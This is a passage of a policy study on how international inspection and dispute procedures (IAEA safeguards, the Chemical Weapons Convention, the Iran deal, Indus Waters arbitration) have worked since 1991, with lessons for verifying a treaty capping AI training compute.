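The IAEA Statute has its own disputes clause, Article XVII, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Disputes about the Statute go to the International Court of Justice if negotiation doesn't settle them, unless the parties agree on another method. The clause makes no exception for findings of non-compliance.

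Only states can be parties to a case before the Court, although that provision looks broader than the arbitration clause. A state that objects to the IAEA's conduct can't sue the agency there, though it might sue another member over the meaning of the Statute. The Board or the General Conference can ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it, but the opinion is not binding. A state and the agency can use arbitration because they signed the safeguards agreement, but a neighbour that suspects the state of cheating has no standing.

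### What Iraq hid beside inspected buildings

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered that Iraq had been working on nuclear weapons for years while under IAEA inspection. At the Al Tuwaitha research centre, Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. It had also separated plutonium and experimented with uranium enrichment elsewhere on the site, partly in buildings next to those that IAEA inspectors visited.

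Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, show how much of Iraq's secret nuclear work the 1971 rules had made possible. Inspectors could not enter the building next door because it was not a strategic point. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate from its own ore, and safeguards did not cover material at that early stage. Iraq did not have to report factories that made enrichment equipment as long as they contained no nuclear material. It also did not have to tell the IAEA about a new plant until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it, so some of its large secret plants were well advanced before it had to report them.

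At least one government had suspected the Al Tarmiya enrichment site before the war. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip would have helped the IAEA much, because requesting a special inspection would have required much stronger evidence. Officials had come to see such requests as confrontational. According to Fisher and Mayhew, the IAEA has not invoked its right to a special inspection since North Korea refused one in 1993.

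The IAEA made some improvements under its existing powers. From 1992 the Board asked states to report new plants much earlier, and inspectors began to take environmental samples at places they could already enter. A few particles of dust can reveal that someone has enriched uranium or separated plutonium nearby. But the agency said it needed new legal authority to get information about every part of a state's nuclear fuel cycle, from mines to waste, and to gain access to it.

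### The Additional Protocol of 1997

The Board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that signs one must report much more, including its uranium mines, its nuclear research without nuclear material, its production of certain equipment and its ten-year plans. It also gives inspectors what the protocol calls complementary access to:

- any place on the site of a declared nuclear plant, on two hours' notice if they are already inspecting there;
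- mines, waste stores and former plants, usually on 24 hours' notice;
- laboratories and workshops that do nuclear-related work without nuclear material, to resolve a question or an inconsistency in the state's reports;
- anywhere else in the country that the agency specifies, to take environmental samples.

Inspectors may not use these rights to check every report mechanically. If something looks wrong, the agency must normally ask the state to explain before requesting access. The protocol has no arbitration clause of its own because the disputes clauses of the safeguards agreement, including their exclusion of the Board's findings, also apply to it.

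The protocol helps the IAEA look for hidden sites, but the work is slow. In 2007, 82 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force. The IAEA found no sign that any of them had diverted declared stocks, but it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 47. It was still evaluating whether the other 35 had anything undeclared. States may also decline to sign, and in early 2009 Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Iran, which all had several nuclear plants, had no protocol in force.

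### Constitutions and private property

Wider access extended inspections to people who had never needed a nuclear licence. A government can easily promise access to a reactor it regulates, but it may have no legal power to let foreign inspectors into a private workshop that makes pumps. An agreement on AI compute would face this difficulty early on, since private companies own most data centres.

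Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) trace the argument through the committee records in the second volume of the *Review*. Egypt wanted the inspection protocol's preamble to take account of each state's constitution and "the demands of sovereignty". Belgium and Algeria proposed making the duty to report subject to national law. The Secretariat answered that a government could then neutralise the protocol by passing a law. Most delegations agreed, as the *Wimbledon* judges had, that a state exercises its sovereignty when it accepts a treaty, and must afterwards adapt its laws.

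Germany and Spain still had a practical problem with private property. The committee settled it by letting states cite constitutional limits on access only at places without nuclear material. A state that is unable to provide access to such a place must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency by other means, such as letting it take samples at an adjacent location. When the committee applied the same words to reports on private research, Mexico warned that they might create loopholes. The chairman insisted that they implied a very serious effort, but the text includes no test of what is reasonable. If a state and the agency disagreed about it, arbitrators could decide.

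The committee applied a similar division to managed access, under which the host can limit what inspectors see during a visit. The state may request it to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial information. The committee rejected "classified information" as a reason because a government can classify anything. Within the permitted categories, the state decides which items are sensitive. The IAEA decides which activities it needs to carry out to give credible assurance that the place contains nothing undeclared, and managed access must not prevent those activities. Each side therefore decides the question it knows most about. If the state refuses access that the IAEA considers necessary, the inspectors can't force their way in, but they can report that they were unable to do their work.

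### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It goes further than the nuclear agreements by letting any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, declared or undeclared. The accused state has no right to refuse. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carry out the inspection.

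The organisation's Executive Council, made up of 41 governments, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 governments, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused can't vote. Abstentions help the accuser, whereas under the test-ban treaty they help the accused. If neither party sits on the Council, the inspection goes ahead when at least 11 members don't vote to stop it.

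The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It can then negotiate the boundary of the site and delay entry for up to 108 hours after the team arrives, although it must start recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the arrival. That delay may be acceptable for chemical weapons, which leave traces that are hard to clean up, but an operator could delete the records of an AI workload in minutes.

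Once inside, the inspectors negotiate managed access with the host. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking for substances relevant to the convention. It may also have the inspectors visit a certain number of buildings, chosen by them at random, instead of all of them. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the accusation in some other way.

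The inspectors report the facts and how well the host cooperated. The Executive Council then considers whether the state has broken the convention, and a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of all Council members, or 28. An accused state can therefore avoid a finding if 14 members vote no or abstain, even though it could not block the inspection. The Council also considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and may make it pay some of the cost. As under the test-ban treaty, two members can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both agree.

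No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The threat of one may have deterred some violations. But accusers also have reason not to request one, because a clever host might have time to remove evidence, and an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and help clear the accused.

### The limits in American law

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host take account of its constitutional obligations on property rights and on "searches and seizures", a phrase from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. The US Senate, which approved the convention with a list of conditions in April 1997, relied heavily on this wording. The IAEA's committee considered the same wording for the Additional Protocol but dropped it.

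If the owner of an American site does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause. A foreign government may be unwilling to show its intelligence to an American court, and a suspicion that states would consider reasonable may not amount to probable cause. The convention allows for this difficulty, provided the United States offers another way to resolve the suspicion.

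Congress went further in the 1998 law implementing the convention, which allows the President to deny any inspection that may threaten national security interests. The convention lets a host protect secrets during a visit but gives it no right to refuse the visit. The United States could therefore follow its own law by refusing an inspection and still break the treaty, since a state cannot use domestic law to excuse breaching an international obligation. The Senate also required that samples taken in the United States be analyzed there, so an accuser would have to rely on laboratories in the country it accuses.

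American law restricts inspections under the Additional Protocol less than it restricts chemical inspections, although the government accepted the protocol voluntarily as a nuclear-weapon state. Under the statute reproduced by Counsel Stack, the government must give a site's owner or operator written notice before inspectors can enter. The American version of the protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance, and *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, sent to the Senate, includes an arrangement that lists particular measures for protecting those activities. This openly negotiated exclusion is easier to defend than the President's power over chemical inspections, because the IAEA accepted it in advance.

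| | Model safeguards agreement, 1971 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 (challenge inspection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathers facts | The state keeps accounts and IAEA inspectors check them | IAEA inspectors, using wider reports, samples and outside information | The organisation's inspectors, after an accusation by a member |
| Who judges | The Board on diversion; arbitrators on other disputes | The same as under the safeguards agreement | The Executive Council, by 28 votes of 41 |
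| Who can block | The state can reject inspectors and refuse a special inspection, but cannot veto the Board's finding | The state can decline to sign; if unable to open a place without nuclear material, it must offer other means | 31 Council members can stop a visit; under American law, so can the President |
| What the host may shield | Areas beyond the strategic points on routine visits; sensitive designs may stay on its premises | Knowledge useful for weapons, safety and security details, and commercial information | Secrets unrelated to chemical weapons |

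## 1991 to 2026: what followed when inspectors reported a violation

Between 1991 and 2026, international inspectors reported serious violations by Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria. The inspectors could only report. Governments decided what to do next, and they imposed sanctions, bargained, went to war or did very little. The quality of the evidence explains only a small part of why their responses differed.

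### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War, inspectors gained the powers they needed to uncover the Iraqi nuclear programme that the IAEA had missed. In April 1991 the Security Council's Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear weapons work, its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA and a new UN Special Commission could inspect any site they chose, and a trade embargo would continue until Iraq complied. Iraq accepted these terms, but its consent mattered less than usual because the Council was acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind a state that does not agree.

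Iraq at first declared almost nothing. An Iraqi engineer defected and told American officials that his country was enriching uranium with huge electromagnets. On 28 June inspectors at a military site near Fallujah saw trucks driving away with the equipment. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads, but the inspectors took photographs, and Iraq admitted to the programme in early July. On 18 July the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iraq in non-compliance, its first such finding against any state.

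By early 1994 the IAEA had destroyed the main plants and shipped the last weapon-usable uranium out of Iraq. When Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995, it also emerged that Iraq had planned, after invading Kuwait in 1990, to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb before the inspectors noticed. Western delegates had seen this danger in the Soviet plan of 1947, and the Gulf War probably did more than the inspections to prevent it.

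The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later. An American search team later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991. The inspectors had been right, but a body without enforcement powers cannot stop governments from acting against its findings.

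### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until 1992. It then declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said that it had separated all of it in a single run in 1990. The IAEA could test this because one isotope, plutonium-241, slowly decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows how long ago the separation took place:

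americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

Here *t* is the number of years since separation, and 14.3 years is the half-life of plutonium-241. The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. The samples pointed to at least three runs, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, whereas a single run would have given one date. The waste did not match the declared plutonium either. The IAEA therefore knew that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, but not whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

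American satellite photographs showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that looked like hidden waste stores. Samples from them might have settled the question. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the Director General, requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. The Council only called on North Korea to reconsider, and China abstained from the vote.

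In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the fuel rods that would have revealed the reactor's history. The United States considered bombing the nuclear site at Yongbyon but negotiated instead. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The agreement let North Korea keep inspectors out of the suspected waste stores until much of the work on the new reactors was complete.

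The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after the test. A panel of UN experts monitored how well states applied them until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

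The inspectors did well to expose a false declaration from a few samples. The 1994 deal delayed the answer to their question but stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, which the Council's resolution had not done. The right to withdraw was a serious weakness. If a compute treaty let states leave on three months' notice, a state accused of breaking the training cap could give notice as soon as inspectors asked for access.

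### Iran, 2002 to 2015

In 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed nuclear work that Iran had hidden. The IAEA then inspected the country and found that it had broken its obligations (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Some of the evidence was ambiguous. Dust from Iranian equipment contained highly enriched uranium, which Iran said had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts, and the IAEA's analysis largely supported this explanation.

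The Board waited until September 2005 to make a formal finding, and until February 2006 to report it to the Security Council, while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran. The Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with the IAEA. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran did not comply, and the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. Russia and China voted for them. The sanctions hurt Iran's economy, but Iran still went from a few hundred enrichment centrifuges to about 19,000.

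In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and contains its full text. For ten years Iran would enrich uranium with at most 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. For 15 years it would enrich to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. In return, the other parties would lift their nuclear sanctions. The IAEA would inspect, and a Joint Commission of the eight participants would supervise the deal.

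Unlike the Additional Protocol, the deal set a deadline for resolving disputes over access. If the IAEA wanted to visit an undeclared site, it had to give Iran its reasons in writing, and Iran could propose another way to resolve the IAEA's concerns. If they had not agreed within 14 days, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise on a solution, with at least five of its eight votes in favor, and Iran then had three days to carry it out. The United States, the three European states and the European Union together held five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access.

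A separate procedure covered complaints that someone was breaking the deal:

1. The Joint Commission had 15 days to resolve the issue.
2. The foreign ministers had another 15 days. Alongside them or in their place, an Advisory Board could give a non-binding opinion. Each side appointed one of its members, and the third was independent.
3. The Joint Commission had up to five days to consider the Advisory Board's opinion.
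4. A complainant who was still dissatisfied, and who considered the breach significant, could stop keeping some or all of its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.
5. The Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically.

The procedure took at most 65 days unless the participants agreed to extend it. Unlike Baruch, the negotiators of 2015 kept the veto. But in the last step, known as "snapback", the Council voted on continuing sanctions relief, so a permanent member could restore the sanctions with its veto and Iran's friends could not prevent it.

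This process was not arbitration, because the Advisory Board's opinion was not binding and the accuser alone decided whether a breach was significant enough to take to the Council. A participant could respond to a small breach by suspending some of its own commitments, but the UN sanctions would return all at once. Iran had also declared that it would treat their return as grounds to stop complying with the deal. Using the strongest penalty would therefore probably destroy the agreement it was supposed to protect.

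### How the procedure worked in practice

The United States stopped taking part in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. IAEA reports had confirmed that Iran was complying, and Iran continued to comply at first. According to Wasil and colleagues, it then reduced its compliance as the American sanctions intensified. The Joint Commission could do little about this because the United States no longer sat on it.

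Britain, France and Germany lodged a formal complaint against Iran under the nuclear deal on 14 January 2020. The parties extended the deadline for resolving it nine days later, and then indefinitely on 4 February, according to a chart by Iran Watch. *The dispute resolution mechanism that could lead to the snap back* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2020) notes that the deal sets no limit on the number or length of extensions. The three countries did not need a deadline because they did not want to end the deal.

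In August 2025, shortly before the right to snapback expired, the three governments notified the Security Council. The Council did not adopt a resolution to keep the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Russia and China deny that the sanctions legally returned. The Russian representative argued that none of the three governments or the United States could use snapback, because the United States had left the deal and the Europeans had broken it.

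On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a new mandate for the experts who would monitor the sanctions. The National reported that the Council's sanctions committee had no chair and could not work. Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions in 2025, but they could make the sanctions much harder to apply. Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member.

### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes

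On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, because Iran had failed during years of investigation to explain uranium traces at undeclared places. The inspectors had not found a bomb or evidence of a decision to build one. But Iran also had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. By an IAEA yardstick, that would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

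Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the inspectors have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is. By the end of June the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

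Iran accused the IAEA of helping the attackers. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, rejected this and said nobody could believe that an IAEA report would trigger military action (Massoud, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*). Israel had prepared the attack for months, so the vote probably did not cause it. Other states may still hesitate to show inspectors their most valuable sites after watching this. The Soviet Union had the same fear during the test-ban talks.

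Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran cancelled them on 20 November after the Board passed another critical resolution. These dates come from an IAEA report of November 2026 that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian.

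A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending it, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But inspectors have since been able to visit only the Bushehr power plant.

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, 15 months after the finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining. Under the IAEA Statute the Board "shall report" non-compliance, but *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article in ABP Live, points out that it had put this off three times. Because the obligation had no deadline, the Board was free to use the report as a bargaining tool. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise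 in futility" because of the Russian and Chinese vetoes, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

The Council met on 27 October after a vote of 11 to 2, which could not be vetoed because it concerned the agenda. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reported that Grossi demanded immediate access at the meeting. On 13 November the IAEA wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It suggested that inspectors return in gradual steps. Six days later, at the Board, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

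Iran's objection is partly legal. Its mission in Vienna argued, in a statement on Tabnak's site, that the safeguards agreement has no rules for wartime and that records of the original negotiations contradict Grossi's claim that no circumstances allow a suspension. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said the IAEA cannot demand inspections of threatened sites while it refuses to condemn attacks on them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

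Iran has a good case for delaying visits to sites that are dangerous to enter, but a much weaker one for withholding written accounts of its uranium, which inspectors could read in Vienna. Arbitrators could in principle rule on what the agreement requires during a war, but they could not protect the sites or the inspectors from bombs.

### Syria and the power to name those responsible

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people near Damascus. UN inspectors confirmed from samples that sarin had been used, but their mandate did not let them identify the attacker. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia helped arrange a deal for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention instead. By June 2014 Syria had handed over its declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes. The threat and the deal together probably achieved more than either would have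 alone.

The attacks continued, often with chlorine, which has many ordinary uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) set up a fact-finding mission that could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council therefore created a joint UN-OPCW team to identify those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for others. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that autumn.

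Britain and its allies then took the matter to the conference of all the convention's members, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's Secretariat identify those who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71.

Russia objected that assigning blame exceeded the OPCW's mandate. It argued that the convention gave the Secretariat technical tasks and that only the Security Council could assign blame. Giving the OPCW that power, in Russia's view, required an amendment, which any member can defeat by voting against it at an amendment conference. Supporters answered that the convention lets the Conference of the States Parties decide any matter within the convention's scope. The rules for investigating alleged use also require inspectors to report any information that might identify the origin of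 a weapon.

The supporters had the better argument, though not an overwhelming one. Who dropped a bomb is a question of fact, and the conference left the legal consequences to governments. But knowing where a weapon came from does not establish who used it, and many states had joined without expecting the Secretariat to name culprits. Russia has also been inconsistent about such powers. In September 2026 the head of Rosatom, its state nuclear company, wanted the IAEA to say who was responsible for attacks on nuclear plants, according to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026). A compute treaty could avoid this dispute by specifying whether inspectors may name the company or ministry behind a forbidden workload.

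In April 2020 the new investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that Russia's support for Syria blocked stricter measures in the Security Council. The OPCW gained access to much more evidence only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

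### What follows detection

Fred Iklé, a researcher at RAND, anticipated many of these problems in *After Detection—What?* (1961), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that a violator would worry about what happened after detection, whereas supporters of arms control assumed that the risk of detection would itself deter cheating. The injured state's leaders might dispute the evidence, hope to save the agreement or fear the consequences of a response, and the public around the world would soon lose interest.

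A simple calculation illustrates the point. A state loses by cheating on average if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that inspectors detect the breach, *q* the chance that other states then act, *L* the loss they can inflict and *G* the gain from cheating. Suppose the loss is five times the gain, so that *p* × *q* must exceed 20%. Inspectors who detect 90% of breaches do not deter cheating if governments act on one finding in ten, because the product is only 9%. Perfect inspectors would raise it to 10%. If governments acted on one finding in four, the original inspectors would be good enough. A body limited to verification directly improves only *p*, although clear evidence may also raise *q*.

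The record separates these two kinds of failure fairly well.

| Case | Detection | Action by governments |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Failed | No finding to act on |
| Iraq, 1991 to 1998 | Succeeded, with defectors' help | Embargo and forced disarmament |
| Iraq, 2002 and 2003 | Inspectors correctly found no revived nuclear programme | Invasion despite their report |
| North Korea, 1992 to 1994 | Exposed a false declaration, but not its size | No sanctions, then a temporary freeze |
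| Iran, 2002 to 2015 | Late, after exiles exposed the work | Sanctions, then a deal |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Past work found, current stocks unknown | Bombing first, UN referral 15 months later |
| Syria, 2013 to 2021 | Succeeded | Most declared weapons removed, later attacks met with air strikes and a loss of votes |

The record since 1991 supports Iklé, because inspectors usually learned enough to justify a response, but governments often could not agree on one. The record probably overstates how well detection worked, since it omits violations that remain secret.

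The law professor Abram Chayes and the lawyer Antonia Handler Chayes thought this emphasis on punishment was mistaken. In *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995), they argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that most breaches come from unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time a state needs to adapt. They thought other members could manage such breaches by asking for explanations, settling questions of interpretation and offering help, whereas sanctions were expensive and states rarely agreed on them. They also argued that sovereignty had come to mean being a member in good standing of the international system, so a government under scrutiny usually wants to justify itself.

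Routine inspection fits this picture. Grossi told the Security Council that in the previous year IAEA inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field and drawn conclusions for 179 states. Almost none of those conclusions were publicly disputed. But Iraq, North Korea and Assad's Syria understood their obligations and had the skill to meet them, and they hid what they were doing. Explanation and help worked in Syria's nuclear case only after Assad's government was gone. In September 2026 Grossi said that the new government's cooperation had resolved the IAEA's old questions about Syria's nuclear work, as Dünya reported.

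The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to Chayes and Chayes in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They suspected that compliance was high because most treaties require little of states. They defined a treaty's depth as how far states depart from what they would have done without it. A state usually gains more by cheating on a deeper treaty while others comply, so preventing cheating requires a stronger punishment. Most of the 179 states in the IAEA's count had no plans for a bomb, so their good record does not refute this argument.

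Iran's case supports only part of this argument. The 2015 deal was deep because it required Iran to give up most of its working centrifuges, and Iran complied while it expected economic relief in return. Its compliance declined after the United States withdrew much of that relief. This suggests that deep restrictions need strong incentives, which can be rewards as well as punishments. A decade of UN sanctions had not stopped Iranian enrichment, and bombing stopped much of it but left the uranium unaccounted for. A cap on AI training that binds the two leading powers would also be deep if both wanted larger models, so explanation and help alone would probably not sustain it.

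### Two readings of the record for AI

Wasil, a policy researcher, concludes from the cases of Iran, Syria and Russia that inspectors supply information governments need, but that enforcement depends on the great powers, and a great power can leave an agreement when its leaders change. A great power can also escape scrutiny. The United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but Wasil notes that the OPCW did not open an official investigation. Wasil accepts that compliance will rise and fall, and thinks an AI agreement should aim to buy time for safety research rather than last forever.

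*Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, which the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote during the bombing of Iran, supports an inspectorate for AI but argues that it would not be enough to prevent crises. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions, but war broke out anyway. Brundage thinks chips should be easier to track than nuclear material because so few companies make them. However, inspectors would face a "last mile" problem. IAEA inspectors in Iran could measure enrichment but could not tell whether the government had decided to build a weapon. Similarly, AI inspectors might count the chips in a data centre without learning that a company had switched off an important safety feature.

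Brundage also worries about breakout time, the interval between a decision to break the rules and the dangerous result. The 2015 deal was meant to keep it at about a year. For AI, Brundage thinks it could be months, but also hours or even seconds. Under the 2015 deal, access could take 24 days and a complaint another 65, or 89 in total. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example would pass the 10^26 FLOP threshold in about 96 days, so under the same deadlines inspectors would have to become suspicious within the first week for the procedure to finish in time.

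## 1960 to 2026: arbitrators and technical experts in water and trade disputes

By 2023 nobody had used the arbitration clause in the IAEA's safeguards agreements, so evidence on how states behave in arbitration has to come from other fields. India and Pakistan have taken disputes over dams to engineers and arbitrators under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have filed more than 600 trade complaints since 1995. In both systems, the people who decide disputes do not run the dams or customs offices involved.

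### Engineers for differences, arbitrators for disputes

The World Bank brokered the Indus treaty, which gives India the three eastern rivers and Pakistan the three western ones. India may still build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers if the plants' designs stay within set limits. Pakistan lies downstream and fears that India could hold water back or release it all at once, so the treaty limits, among other things, how much water a plant can store and how low in the dam its gates can be.

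Pakistan can object to an Indian design, and the objection may go through three stages. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* explains that "questions" go to a commission with one member from each country, "differences" to a neutral expert, and "disputes" to a court of arbitration. The expert is an engineer, whom the Bank appoints if the two governments cannot agree on one. The court has seven seats, filled as follows:

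1. Each state appoints two arbitrators within 30 days of the request.
2. The states try to agree on three "umpires": a chair, an engineer and an international lawyer.
3. If they fail, they draw lots to decide which outside authorities will choose the umpires. In 2016 the lots fell on the President of the World Bank, the head of Imperial College London and the Chief Justice of the United States.
4. If one state stays away from the draw, the Bank's President nominates someone to draw the lots.

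A state that boycotts the process loses its own two arbitrators but cannot keep the three umpires from taking their seats.

### Baglihar and Kishenganga

The dispute over Baglihar, a dam India was building on the Chenab, was the first to go beyond the commission, according to ASIL Insights (2025). Pakistan asked for a neutral expert in January 2005, and the Bank chose Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss civil engineer. He held five rounds of talks with both governments, visited the site and gave his decision on 12 February 2007, according to Water Power Magazine.

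One of the main issues was pondage, the water a plant may store briefly to generate electricity when demand is high. India had designed for 37.5 million cubic metres. Pakistan put the correct figure at 6.22 million, according to Countercurrents. Lafitte allowed 32.56 million, so India gave up about 16% of the difference between its figure and Pakistan's. He also had India lower the planned 144.5-metre dam by 1.5 metres, according to Rediff's *World Bank expert clears Baglihar project* (2007).

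Both governments announced that they had won. India said Lafitte had upheld the overall design (Indian Embassy in the United States, *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert*, 2007). Pakistan's water minister told reporters that the design violated the treaty (Business Recorder, *Baglihar dam design violates treaty*, 2007). A decision on several separate numbers lets each government claim some success at home, which probably makes it easier to accept than a single verdict of guilty or innocent.

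Lafitte's job was to settle engineering questions, but he had to interpret the treaty to do so. He held that the treaty let him apply current good practice in dam building, which favours large gates low in the dam to flush out sediment. These gates worry Pakistan because they can also empty the reservoir.

The Kishenganga case went to a court of arbitration on 17 May 2010. India wanted to divert water from the Kishenganga river, which Pakistan calls the Neelum, to a power station. Seven arbitrators heard the case, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Order on Interim Measures* (2011) lists both lawyers and engineers on India's side. The court upheld India's right to divert the water but ordered it to leave at least 9 cubic metres a second in the river. India had proposed 4.25, according to SANDRP's *International Court Asks India to Release More Water*, and an Indian spokesman quoted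 in The Tribune's *Kishenganga* (2013) put Pakistan's demand at 100.

Either state may ask for a new figure seven years after the first diversion, according to the court's press release, reproduced in Practical Academic's *Final Award in the Kishanganga Arbitration and Related Documents* (2013). This is a sensible way to rule on facts that will change. The court also barred India from emptying reservoirs to flush sediment, except in an emergency. It rejected Lafitte's approach as a general rule but did not reopen Baglihar.

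Baglihar took 25 months from request to decision and Kishenganga 43. India built both plants, and neither government walked out.

### Both procedures at once

On 19 August 2016 Pakistan asked for another court to examine the Kishenganga plant again, along with a planned plant at Ratle on the Chenab. Among other things, it objected to the amount of pondage, which was 7.55 million cubic metres at Kishenganga and 23.86 million at Ratle. On 4 October India asked for a neutral expert on essentially the same questions.

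The World Bank began to arrange both, but its President paused the appointments from December 2016 until March 2022. The Bank describes its role as "limited and procedural", yet the pause delayed the case by more than five years, and India opened the Kishenganga plant in the meantime. Appointment by default protects a claimant whose opponent refuses to cooperate, but it doesn't prevent delays by the appointing authority.

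In October 2022 the Bank let both procedures go ahead. Michel Lino became the neutral expert, and Sean Murphy, an American law professor, became chair of the court. India refused to recognise the court and appointed no members, so the court has five members, two of them chosen by Pakistan.

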